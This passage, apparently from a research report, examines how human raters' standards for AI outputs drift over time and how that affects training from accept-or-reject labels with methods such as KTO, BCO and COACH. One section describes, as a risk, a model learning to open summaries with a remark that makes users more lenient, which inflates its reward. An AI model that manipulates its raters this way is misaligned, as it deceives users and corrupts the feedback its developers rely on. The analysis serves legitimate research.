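Chen and colleagues think the best explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes makes the opposite outcome more likely. A judge who has just granted asylum may feel that the next applicant probably doesn't deserve it. The effect was stronger after two decisions in the same direction and when cases came close together in time. They found less support for other explanations, such as informal quotas, but couldn't rule out the kind of contrast effect seen in laboratory experiments.

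These shifts are small in the acceptance formula. For a case with an even chance of approval, a drop of 3.3 points corresponds to a rise in τ of about 0.13, and a drop of 8 points corresponds to a rise of about 0.32. The colored-dot experiments described earlier produced a much larger shift, about 2.4 units for one borderline dot. Even so, Chen and colleagues estimated that about 2% of asylum rulings would have gone the other way if the previous case had not affected them.

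### The sizes compared

The records use different units, but most of them show how far a standard moves in response to a given change:

| Standard | What changes | How far the standard moves | Time involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum income for one's own household | Own income is 1% higher | Up 0.4% to 0.7% | Mostly within two years in the Dutch panel |
| Amount a US family needs to get along | Average income rises by 1% | Up 0.6% to 1.0% | Decades |
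| Comfort temperature with natural ventilation | Outdoor average rises by 1°C | Up about 0.3°C | Days to weeks |
| Comfort temperature with air conditioning | Outdoor average rises by 1°C | Up about 0.04°C | Not clear |
| Patients' ratings of their own health | Illness or treatment | 0.08 to 0.32 standard deviations, in either direction | Often months |
| Officials' decisions | The previous case was approved | Chance of approval down 1.5 to 8 points | Mainly the next case |

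The large shifts follow lasting changes in people's circumstances, such as a higher income or a hot summer. The new standard lasts as long as the new circumstances do, and it can move back, as it did in Russia and does every winter in naturally ventilated buildings. A single previous case has only a small effect, which the next case soon replaces.

These two kinds of shift would cause different problems for AI training. If a company shows answers to raters in random order, the effect of the previous answer mostly averages out over thousands of labels, but a shared rise in standards doesn't. For the contract user, five months of better assistants would probably matter more than the answer they read just before the summary. However, none of these records involves judging text, and a shift in how much money or warmth people need may be a poor guide to how quickly readers' standards rise.

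## Repeated ratings of AI outputs by the same people

The most direct way to test whether readers have a stable standard for AI text is to have them rate the same text twice. Few researchers have done this, and most of them used small groups or short gaps between ratings. They found that people often contradict themselves, but saw only weak signs that standards move in one direction.

### One research idea, rated twice

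In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, a median of 23 days apart. In each round, every researcher rated seven ideas related to their own field. An AI system had generated six of them, and the seventh, the control, came from a recent paper by someone else. The control was the same in both rounds, but the researchers didn't know they would see an idea again. All seven ideas had the same layout so that the control would not stand out.

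The researchers scored each idea's overall quality from 0 to 10 and rated it on eight criteria, such as originality, clarity and how easy it would be to carry out. They gave 7,938 ratings in all, but the conclusions about stability rest mainly on 126 of them, the two overall scores each researcher gave the control.

The reliability of these scores was 0.59 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.76), where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score twice. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a single researcher's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before one could be confident that their opinion had changed.

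The control's average score rose by 0.44 points, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no real change. Different ways of handling outliers gave rises of 0.31 to 0.48, and only some of these were statistically significant. If the true rise were 0.44, a study of this size would detect it only about a third of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 200 researchers.

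The researchers who waited longer between rounds also didn't change their scores more, although one would expect drift to grow with time. A separate group of 24 rated the same seven ideas in both rounds, which gave 168 repeated scores instead of 63. Their scores rose by only 0.13 points on average, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51. The study therefore shows inconsistency much more clearly than the drift in its title.

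Even if the rise was real, the researchers may not have lowered their standards. The control may have been easier to follow on a second reading. It also scored well above the AI ideas, so it may have looked better once the researchers had seen more of them. In the acceptance formula, both effects would change the perception error b and leave τ unchanged.

The researchers' priorities seem to have been steadier than their scores. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each of eight criteria contributed to the overall score and found no significant change in any of the weights. The smallest adjusted p-value was 0.071, so a change in one weight may have gone undetected.

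Clarity had the second-largest weight but the lowest reliability, 0.28, even though the control's text was identical both times. The researchers rated clarity on a three-point scale, which leaves little variation to measure, so the figure may exaggerate the inconsistency. Still, when people apply a criterion inconsistently, their overall verdicts can change even if the weight they give it stays the same.

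### A gain that disappeared

The AI system produced 100 candidate ideas for each researcher, and a language model scored them on the eight criteria. For the first round, Zhang and colleagues picked six ideas using weights they had set themselves. Between rounds, they used the first-round ratings of 41 faculty members to bring the model's scores and the weights closer to human judgments. They then picked six ideas from the same 100 for the second round.

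The second round's AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first round's. The control's score rose by 0.44 points, although its text had not changed. After the team subtracted each researcher's change on the control, the second round's ideas scored 0.16 points lower than the first's, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning to a single round of ratings produces gains that don't last. Their interval is also consistent with a real gain, since its upper end is above the 0.29 they started with. Much of the uncertainty comes from the correction, because one person's second rating of one idea is a very noisy measure of how their standard has changed. The standard error is about 0.28 points for the average change in the control and about 0.31 for the corrected gain.

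The correction also assumes that scores for AI ideas drift as much as scores for the control. In the group of 24, whose repeated ideas were mostly AI-generated, scores rose by only 0.13 points. Subtracting 0.13 instead would leave a gain of 0.16 points. Because that group consisted of different people, the calculation only illustrates how much the answer depends on the choice of control.

The tuned system also had little room to improve, because nearly half of the ideas it picked had already appeared in the first round. Among ideas that appeared in only one round, the raw gain was 0.57 points, but the corrected gain was 0.12, also too small to distinguish from zero.

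### What the reliability means for a thumbs-up

The researchers gave scores, but a company collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would want to know how often a label would stay the same. A simple model gives an estimate. Suppose that scores in each round follow a bell curve, that the correlation between the rounds is ρ, and that the threshold is at the median, so half of the items pass. Then

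P(same label) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

The formula can be explained geometrically with an arrow that points in a random direction from the center of a circle. Each of the two ratings has a line through the center that divides the circle into a "pass" half and a "fail" half, and the cosine of the angle between the lines is ρ. The labels differ only if the arrow lands in one of the two wedges that are in the pass half for one rating and the fail half for the other. With a correlation of 0.59, the angle is about 54 degrees. The wedges then take up 54/180 of the circle, or 30%, so the labels agree 70% of the time.

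Random labels would agree 50% of the time. The reliability interval of 0.35 to 0.76 corresponds to agreement of 61% to 77%, and 90% agreement would require a correlation of 0.95.

The 70% is an average over easy and hard items. In the same model, an item whose true quality is exactly at the threshold gets the same label twice only half the time. This rises to 79% for an item one standard deviation of true quality from the threshold, and 98% for one two standard deviations away.

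When most outputs pass, the overall agreement rate can be misleading. If the threshold is low enough for 84% of items to pass, the first and second labels agree about 82% of the time, but only about 45% of the items that first got a thumbs-down would get one again. A developer who studies thumbs-down ratings to find an assistant's faults would be relying on the less repeatable label.

Under this model, noise alone would change the label on 30% of items between January and June, half from thumbs-up to thumbs-down and half the reverse. If the researchers' 0.44-point shift were real, it would raise the share that passed from 50% to about 57%. Noise would therefore matter more than the shift for any one label, but across thousands of labels the reversals would largely cancel out, leaving the rise of about seven percentage points.

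The 0.59 may not carry over to other settings. Each faculty member's field had its own control idea, so the figure partly reflects lasting differences between generous and strict raters. Those differences make scores look more repeatable than one person's ratings of many ideas would be. But the control ideas all came from cited papers, and ratings of ideas that varied more in quality would be more repeatable.

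### Repeated choices and labels in smaller studies

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test of how consistently people choose between answers. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored personal information about the participant, and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

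Participants who had called one answer "much better" chose it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". The 59% comes from only 29 comparisons, so the true rate could be close to 50%. Switching to "about the same" also counted as a change, so random ratings would have matched the earlier ones less than half the time.

About a third of the choices changed, even though these people were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially. A change in the participants' threshold for "good enough" is unlikely to be the reason, since it would normally affect both answers in a pair equally. The participants must have seen the answers differently the second time, given different weight to their strengths, or chosen partly at random.

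*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) studies the growing use of "rather than" in papers on language technology. Its ratings are closer to thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Two of the authors labeled 1,000 examples as annoying, legitimate or unsure, without knowing whether each came from 2019 or from 2026, when many authors were writing with AI help. In each of two batches, 40 early examples appeared again later, unmarked.

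| What people judged | Time between judgments | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One research idea per person, 63 people | Median of 23 days | About 70%, calculated from the reliability |
| 75 pairs of AI answers, 10 people | 3 days | 68% |
| 80 uses of "rather than", first annotator | Within the same batch | 76% |
| 80 uses of "rather than", second annotator | Within the same batch | 84% |

The higher figures for "rather than" may partly reflect chance, because both annotators called most examples legitimate and random labels in the same proportions would often have matched. They agreed with each other much less about which examples were annoying. Of the 66 examples that annoyed the second annotator, only 19 also annoyed the first.

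The second annotator found 5.6% of the 2026 examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, so it seems to have jumped between them. This jump corresponds to a rise of about 0.6 in τ in the acceptance formula. The first annotator's rate was almost the same in both batches, 11.5% and 11.6%, which suggests the second batch was not simply worse. The rise in the second annotator's rate over the whole task was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

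In a later session with new examples, the first annotator's rate rose to 17.9%, while the second's fell to 5.0%. These abrupt changes in opposite directions look more like an effect of the day or the particular examples than steady drift. The hidden repeats couldn't distinguish between these explanations because each one appeared in the same batch as its original. A developer who compared repeats only within a session could likewise miss a change between sessions.

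Both annotators had helped write the paper and expected the 2026 examples to annoy them more. They also labeled the second batch after analyzing the first. The first annotator reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase as the work went on. Ordinary users may develop a similar sensitivity to phrases an assistant uses often, but they don't usually spend days looking for them.

Agreement between people can also fall as a labeling project goes on. In Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, three students labeled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, where 1 is perfect. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which may be a sign of fatigue. But the students didn't relabel old tweets,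 so we can't tell from the drop in agreement whose standard changed, or whether anyone's did.

### When people may have no standard

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many people who rate AI outputs have no settled view of them. Averaging each person's repeated judgments would help if they had such a view and expressed it imperfectly. The paper draws on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. A *non-attitude* is an answer given without a real opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

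Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form when asked. A developer can learn something about what a person values from a constructed preference, but not from a non-attitude. The researchers looked for both in two public datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for AI responses, and PluriHarms contains scores for how harmful requests to an AI system are.

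In PRISM, one person saw an AI system answer "Hello" with the same short greeting on three occasions, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, because a routine greeting gives people almost nothing to have a preference about. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call this a constructed preference, since the answer could seem balanced at one moment and evasive at another.

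They sorted 44 such cases and classified 57% as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences and 9% as errors in carrying out the task. They classified the one remaining case as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. These percentages don't measure how common inconsistency is, because in all 44 cases a person's scores had differed by at least 15 points. The classification depends partly on the content, so it isn't surprising that all the inconsistent scores for generic content were classified as non-attitudes.

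The PluriHarms data had no exact repeats, so the researchers compared each person's scores for requests with similar meanings. When they judged two requests equivalent, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another. But the analysis included only three equivalent pairs, and raters may have noticed differences in meaning that the researchers considered unimportant.

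The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Random noise around a shared standard would probably not produce such a one-sided difference. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent people, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests.

Removing inconsistent people changes the panel's makeup as well as its noise. The people who remain may have stricter standards, like Zhang and Esposito's second interview reviewer. Part of the link may also come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. The 18.6% therefore shows that the choice of judges matters, but not that the new verdicts are more accurate.

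Inattention could also explain some of the inconsistency, though Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of it, so a company couldn't avoid the problem just by selecting raters with particular traits.

Someone rating a contract summary usually has more basis for a judgment than someone rating a greeting. But this also depends on why they wanted the summary. A tenant in a dispute may know exactly which clauses matter, while a user who was just curious may have no view on whether the summary is good enough until asked to rate it.

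### Criteria that change during grading

People can also change their minds about what counts as quality. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this *criteria drift*. They watched nine professionals use a tool that helps people build automatic checks for AI outputs. The AI system had to pick out up to three well-known people, places or other named things from each tweet and describe them. The professionals graded its outputs as good or bad, and the tool searched for checks that matched their grades.

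Two participants first required everything the system picked out to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the outputs broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Others added criteria when they saw a kind of mistake they hadn't thought of. Some went back and changed earlier grades. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with previous grades, which would have made the labels look more reliable than the participant's opinions were.

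Shankar and colleagues describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade outputs to discover their criteria. As one participant put it, "it's hard to know until you see it." The researchers doubt that more time would solve the problem, because people were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. A new model would produce different outputs, which could lead people to change their criteria again.

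This differs from drift in the threshold τ. When someone decides that a summary must mention the notice period, they change what they mean by quality, and summaries that omit it fall in the ranking. A stricter threshold would make every summary less likely to be accepted without changing their order.

Zhang and colleagues gave researchers eight fixed criteria to apply to ideas related to their own fields, and found no significant change in the researchers' weights. This may not contradict criteria drift, because Shankar and colleagues' participants had to decide for themselves what mattered in an unfamiliar task. Criteria may well be steadier when people already know the subject and someone else has written the list.

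Criteria drift may only be a reaction to the outputs people happen to see. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have learned that it was too rigid, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage, as Simon's satisficers do when good options are hard to find. In the second case, the revised rule would describe what the model could do more than what the participants needed.

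In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for AI advice. Participants first wrote criteria after reading only the request, then saw three AI answers and could revise or add to their list. The researchers confirmed that criteria changed and found that the later ones converged on features present in the answers.

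This convergence supports the objection, but the experts' first lists show that they had some standards before they saw any output. One dietitian required that any recommended breakfast cereal provide less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fiber. Another wanted weight-loss advice to avoid specific diets such as intermittent fasting. Szymanski and colleagues found that experts drew on such specialist knowledge especially before they saw any outputs.

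Reacting to outputs can also reveal a requirement a person had all along. A tenant might never think to write "do not invent clauses", yet would reject a summary that invented one. To separate discovery from adaptation, researchers could show similar people different sets of outputs and compare the criteria they ended up with. The groups' criteria should become more alike if people are discovering requirements they already had, but should fit each group's own set if people are adapting to what they see. Szymanski and colleagues showed everyone the same three answers for each request, so they couldn't make this comparison.

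### When the question or the comparison changes

Judgments of the same outputs can change with the form of the question. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual AI responses and, separately, choices between pairs of the same responses. They then checked whether people chose the response with the higher score. The scores and choices disagreed in 58% of 500 human comparisons.

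That figure includes ties, such as two responses that both scored 6 but people preferred one of them. Different people making the same choices also agreed only about 63% of the time, so the form of the question can't explain all the disagreement. But Bansal and colleagues also found signs that people attended to different qualities when scoring responses than when comparing them. In one example, annotators scored the denser response higher but chose the more accurate one when they saw the two side by side.

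Ratings also depend on the other outputs in the test. In *The limits of the Mean Opinion Score for speech synthesis evaluation* (2024), Sébastien Le Maguer, Simon King and Naomi Harte repeated a 2013 listening test with the original synthetic voices, then changed which voices listeners heard alongside them. Scores changed little when the original set stayed together, but they shifted when the test included much better or much worse voices. The listeners were not the same people as in 2013, so the study does not test individual memory. Years of exposure to better synthetic voices seem to have affected scores less than the other voices in the test did.

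A judge may also have a particular role in mind. Suppose a company's managers expect more from an employee than from a contractor. A manager could then accept an analysis from a contractor but reject the same analysis from an employee without being inconsistent. If one manager gave it a thumbs-up with a contractor in mind and another gave it a thumbs-down with an employee in mind, a training set would show a disagreement about quality where there was none.

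## What a model learns from accept-or-reject labels

If users' standards rise between January and June, their labels from those months may still train a good model. This depends on how the training method uses each label and which answers users judged by which standard.

### What each kind of label reveals

In a comparison, a threshold that applies equally to both summaries cancels:

σ((q₁ − τ) − (q₂ − τ)) = σ(q₁ − q₂)

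A summary that is one unit better therefore wins 73% of comparisons, whether the judge is strict or lenient. Perception errors remain in the formula, which becomes σ((q₁ + b₁) − (q₂ + b₂)), so a summary that only looks better still has an advantage. The threshold also remains if the judge holds the two summaries to different standards, like the manager who expects more from an employee than from a contractor.

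If two summaries differ in quality by one unit, judges prefer the better one 73% of the time, whether both are excellent or both are useless. Accept-or-reject labels from the same judges would distinguish these pairs. But the chance of acceptance depends only on the sum q + b − τ, so strict judges and poor outputs can lead to the same acceptance rate. When b = 0, for example, a 27% acceptance rate may come from an average summary (q = 0) with strict judges (τ = 1), or a poor summary (q = −1) with average judges (τ = 0).

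Training on comparisons can also make a model less likely to give the better answer. Afanasyev and Iov (2026) point out in *SLIME* that some pairwise methods reward only the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected answers. Cutting the preferred answer's probability from 10% to 5% and the rejected one's from 10% to 1% widens that gap, although the model now gives the better answer half as often. Methods that use binary labels reward a higher probability for each accepted answer separately. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that accepted and rejected answers can still both become less likely if the training steps are too large.

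### Letting judges reject every answer

A judge can also compare answers and say whether any of them is acceptable. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, model judges who either choose the best of several answers or reject them all. An answer's reward is the log-odds of choosing it over rejecting everything:

R(y) = log P(choose y) − log P(reject all)

Suppose judges choose summary A 60% of the time, choose B 20% and reject both the remaining 20%. A's reward is log 3, or about 1.1, and B's is 0, which puts B at the threshold. If judges instead chose A 15% of the time and B 5%, the rewards would be about −1.7 and −2.8. Judges prefer A to B three to one in both cases, so an ordinary comparison would not distinguish them.

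At least one public dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, lets judges mark both answers as invalid, but its creators left those cases out of training. Rho and Lee show why such cases are useful. In their experiment on the sentiment of film reviews, a system that always picked the highest-scoring answer let through more than twice as many unacceptable answers with 32 candidates as with one. Checking candidates against the learned threshold cut these failures by 70%.

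Zero on this scale is the judges' threshold at the time they gave the labels. Rho and Lee let the threshold vary with the prompt, because people demand more precision from a factual answer than from a creative one, but they don't let it vary over time. If the judges became stricter, the same text could move from above zero to below it.

Developers can also shift the reward's zero point by accident. Suppose judges see one answer at a time and accept 90% of them, and a developer resamples the data so that half the labels are acceptances. By Rho and Lee's formula, this lowers every reward by about 2.2. An answer that 80% of judges accept would then look like one that only 31% accept. The ranking of answers would not change, but a system with a cutoff of zero would reject many good ones.

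### When a moving threshold does no harm

The RLHF objective from the start of the report, reward minus a penalty for straying, has a known best solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities of all answers to prompt x add up to 1. Suppose the reward r is the log-odds of acceptance, q + b − τ. If τ rises by one unit for every answer to the prompt, each exponential and Z(x) shrink by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same.

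This works even if the shift differs for every prompt. Users can be strict about contract summaries and lenient about poems without distorting what the model learns about either, because the two are never alternative replies to the same request.

However, the reward has to be in log-odds. Take two summaries with qualities of 2 and 1. Their log-odds of acceptance differ by 1 at any threshold, but their acceptance rates differ by 15 percentage points when the threshold τ is 0, by 24 when it is 1.5 and by 3 when it is 5. If a developer used the acceptance rate as the reward, how strongly training favored the better summary would depend on the judges' mood.

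An otherwise harmless shift in judges' standards can still lead them to accept nearly everything or nearly nothing, and each label then adds little information about which answers are better. A label on an answer with a 5% chance of acceptance provides about a fifth as much statistical information as one on an answer with a 50% chance.

### When it does harm

The threshold doesn't cancel out when users judge different answers to the same prompt by different standards. Suppose an old model writes summaries with q = 0, and users judge them in January with τ = 0. A new model writes summaries with q = 1, but users judge them in June, when their threshold has risen to τ = 1. Both models get a thumbs-up 50% of the time. A reward model trained on the combined labels would score their summaries equally, although users comparing the two side by side would choose the new one 73% of the time.

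If the threshold had risen to 2 by June, the new model's acceptance rate would be 27%. Training would then favor the old model's way of writing. Adding the date of each label to the reward model's input wouldn't help, because all the June labels are for the new model's outputs and all the January labels are for the old model's.

Suppose instead that users judge half of each model's summaries in January and half in June, while their threshold still rises from 0 to 1. The old model's overall acceptance rate is then 38% and the new one's is 62%. The gap in log-odds is 0.94, close to the true difference of 1, because both models are now judged against the same mix of thresholds.

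Differences between judges can cause the same problem as changes over time. For example, paying users might get longer answers and have higher standards than free users. If long and short answers all have quality q = 1, free users with a threshold of 0 would accept 73% of the short ones, while paying users with a threshold of 1 would accept 50% of the long ones. The reward model would then learn to score longer answers lower, even though they are equally good.

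Threshold shifts are most troublesome when the model itself can cause them, as with the opening remark about how hard contracts are to summarize. If the remark lowers users' thresholds by one unit and changes nothing else, the reward for any summary that includes it rises by one unit. With β at 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of including the remark by e², or about 7.4. Comparisons would give some protection if the remark made the judge more lenient toward both summaries, but not if it made the summary containing it look better.

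### Judges who grade improvement

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that people's feedback depended on how well the learner had done before. The researchers asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares. They told participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and it behaved accordingly in the first two rounds. In the third round, every dog took a safe but roundabout route.

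Participants rated each step from −50 (harsh punishment) to 50 (generous reward). The first step of the third round was identical for everyone. People whose dog had been bad gave it an average of 9.8, those whose dog had been alright gave it −18.3, and those whose dog had been good gave it −10.8. Only the first group clearly differed from the others.

This would mislead an algorithm that treated each rating as a fixed property of the step. But a learner can use such ratings if it treats them as an *advantage*, meaning how much better an action is than what the learner usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH on this idea. Their proof that it keeps improving requires only that the average feedback on an action equal the action's value minus a baseline that is the same for every action in that situation. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm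 With Eligibility Trace* later proved that a variant converges when feedback is an advantage.

The free choice of baseline matters because the participants' feedback didn't quite match the advantages. A dog that repeats its usual behavior has an advantage of zero, yet people punished the "alright" dog for repeating its behavior. They may have wanted the shortest route all along. COACH can still work with such a demanding standard as long as it applies equally to all the dog's options.

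The baseline plays the same role as τ. A rising baseline does no harm when a model learns from each rating as it arrives and then discards it. It causes problems when a developer stores ratings from several versions of a model and trains on all of them as if they shared a baseline. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a related failure in a robot. Trainers tend to praise a behavior less once the robot has learned it, and under an older algorithm, TAMER, this could cause the robot to unlearn the behavior.

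### How KTO uses a thumbs-up

KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs no separate reward model. Each example is a prompt, an answer and a label of "desirable" or "undesirable". KTO measures how far training has changed the probability of the answer:

r(x, y) = log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

This is the *implied reward*. It is 0 before training, 0.69 if the answer has become twice as likely, and −0.69 if half as likely. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the pairwise method that KTO was designed to match, uses the same quantity but compares it between two answers.

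Next, KTO compares the implied reward with a reference point, z₀, which is the average implied reward over everything the model might write. That average is the KL divergence between the current model and its starting point. The result goes through a value function:

- for a desirable answer, v = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀))
- for an undesirable answer, v = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r))

The weights λ_D and λ_U determine how much each kind of label counts, and β controls how quickly the value levels off. Training maximizes the average v. With β at 0.1, both weights at 1, an implied reward of 10 and a reference point of 4, a desirable answer has a value of 0.65. The same answer labeled undesirable has a value of 0.35, so training would tend to make it less likely.

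If the model makes a desirable answer more likely by changing its behavior everywhere, the reference point z₀ also rises and the value barely improves. To improve the value more, the model has to learn what distinguishes desirable answers from the rest.

Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it. They take a small batch of examples, pair each prompt with the answer to the next prompt, average the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replace any negative average with 0. They admit the estimate is biased, but argue that people's reference points would be biased too, because people give too much weight to outputs they have recently judged.

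### The 2024 results

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the model Zephyr-β-SFT on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated ratings, in their best-known comparison. GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard tests difficult reasoning.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with only one answer from each pair | 50.0 | 49.9 |
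| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with undesirable answers counting double | 47.0 | 30.5 |

KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K, and removing KTO's reference point reduced that lead by 4.0 points. But on a multilingual question-answering test, KTO scored 31.2, below both DPO (36.5) and the starting model (36.3).

The researchers also had workers compare answers from trained models with answers written for a public dataset. The workers preferred KTO's answer in 72.9% of 214 comparisons and DPO's in 62.1% of another 214. In another experiment, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples and gave the rest more weight.

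KTO's designers expected binary labels to be a weaker signal than comparisons, but hoped the larger supply of cheap labels would compensate. They were surprised that KTO did so well on the same data. One explanation they offer is that labels have little effect in KTO when they strongly contradict what the model has learned. With β at 0.1, an answer whose implied reward is 60 below the reference point has about a hundredth of the influence of one at the reference point. A mistaken thumbs-up on a terrible answer would therefore do little damage late in training.

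Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that when judges disagree, KTO can favor the majority's answer in cases where DPO does not. Suppose 60% of judges prefer answer A, 40% prefer B, and the starting model is twice as likely to write B. With β at 1, the best DPO policy makes A only 1.5 times as likely relative to B as before, so B remains more likely. KTO, with equal weights, keeps pushing the model toward A as long as most labels favor it. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone would consider it fair to side with the majority. They also say that DPO should work better when comparisons are consistent and contain little noise.

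### How much of KTO is about people

KTO's main experiments took their labels from preference pairs rather than from real judgments of "good enough". The preferred answer in each pair was labeled desirable and the other undesirable, which the paper describes as a naive assumption. Suppose the answers in one pair have qualities of 3 and 2, and those in another have qualities of 0 and −1. The answer with a quality of 2 is then labeled undesirable and the one with a quality of 0 desirable, which no single threshold could produce. KTO's success with such data suggests that training can work without a consistent threshold across prompts, but it is not evidence that people have one.

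Training on only one answer from each pair shows that KTO doesn't need both, but the label on the remaining answer still comes from a comparison.

The reference point doesn't come from people either. Before training begins, the model and its starting point are identical, so KTO's z₀ is 0 whether the labels came from a strict panel or a lenient one. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping z₀ at 0 throughout training in some cases, such as when the model has already been trained to imitate the desirable answers. The 4.0-point loss from removing the reference point shows that it helps training, but not that it matches what users expect.

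KTO also departs from prospect theory by weighing desirable and undesirable answers equally by default. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried counting undesirable answers double, which is close to Kahneman and Tversky's estimate of how much more people weigh losses than gains. The model's scores fell sharply on both tests in the table, although its coding score rose slightly. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that heavier weights on undesirable answers might suit tasks such as preventing toxic output. They also say that the value function, which comes from studies of monetary gambles, almost certainly differs from how people judge text.

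Prospect theory also holds that people misjudge probabilities, for example by overestimating the chance of rare events. KTO leaves this out because users never see the full range of what a model might write. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) add it in a follow-up paper, *Humanline*. They prove that clipping, a common way to limit how much each training step changes a model, reproduces a human bias in perceiving probability. When they built such distortions into KTO and other methods, training on stored data matched training on freshly generated answers and ran up to six times faster.

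These results support prospect theory as a source of ideas for training. But *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) presents a method that learns from binary labels on single answers without a model of human preferences, so training on such labels doesn't require prospect theory to be right.

### What a stricter panel does to KTO

The proof that a uniform shift is harmless applies to a reward measured in log-odds. KTO doesn't estimate log-odds. From the equations in Ethayarajh and colleagues' proof about disagreement, one can work out how it treats an answer that a share p of judges accept. The push on that answer is proportional to

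p · λ_D − (1 − p) · λ_U

With equal weights, KTO raises the probability of answers that most judges accept and lowers the probability of answers that most reject. A summary with q = 1 has a 73% acceptance rate when the threshold τ is 0, so training makes it more likely. At τ = 1, the acceptance rate is 50%, and the upward and downward pushes cancel. At τ = 2, it falls to 27%, and training makes the same summary less likely.

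A better summary still fares better than a worse one, even if raters usually reject both. When τ is 3, summaries with qualities of 2 and 1 have acceptance rates of 27% and 12%. KTO makes both less probable, but at the start of training it pushes the worse one down about 1.6 times as hard. The probability they lose shifts to other answers, which may include some that nobody has rated.

KTO's tolerance of noise offers little protection against a shift that affects a whole batch of labels. At the start of training, every answer has an implied reward of 0 and every label has its full influence. Once the model has learned from thousands of other labels, a single mistaken one may stand out, but the shifted labels look like ordinary data.

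Adjusting the weights helps more. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing λ_D and λ_U so that the desirable answers count as much in total as the undesirable ones, or up to 1.5 times as much. If only one answer in 11 is desirable, λ_D should be at least 10 times λ_U. With a ratio of exactly 10, the pushes balance for an answer accepted 9% of the time, which is the average rate. KTO then favors answers that are accepted more often than average, however strict the panel is. This mostly removes the effect of a shared rise in standards, along with the information about whether the average answer is good enough.

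### Treating a thumbs-up as a classification

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, give an explanation of why binary labels work that doesn't rely on prospect theory. Their method, BCO, trains the model as a classifier that predicts thumbs-up or thumbs-down, using β times KTO's implied reward as the log-odds. They prove that the classifier's error is always larger than DPO's error on the corresponding pairs. Reducing the classifier's error therefore lowers an upper bound on DPO's error, even though the model is never trained on comparisons.

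BCO also subtracts a number, δ, from every reward. It is the midpoint between the average rewards of thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers. Like KTO's z₀, it is computed from the model and the labels, without asking users where their threshold lies.

Jung and colleagues also address how training on labels from real use can confuse the type of request with the quality of the answer. For example, if an assistant writes well but codes badly, most of its thumbs-up ratings will be on writing and most of its thumbs-down ratings on code. BCO estimates each prompt's chance of getting a thumbs-up, and multiplies the weight of thumbs-down labels by that chance divided by the chance of a thumbs-down.

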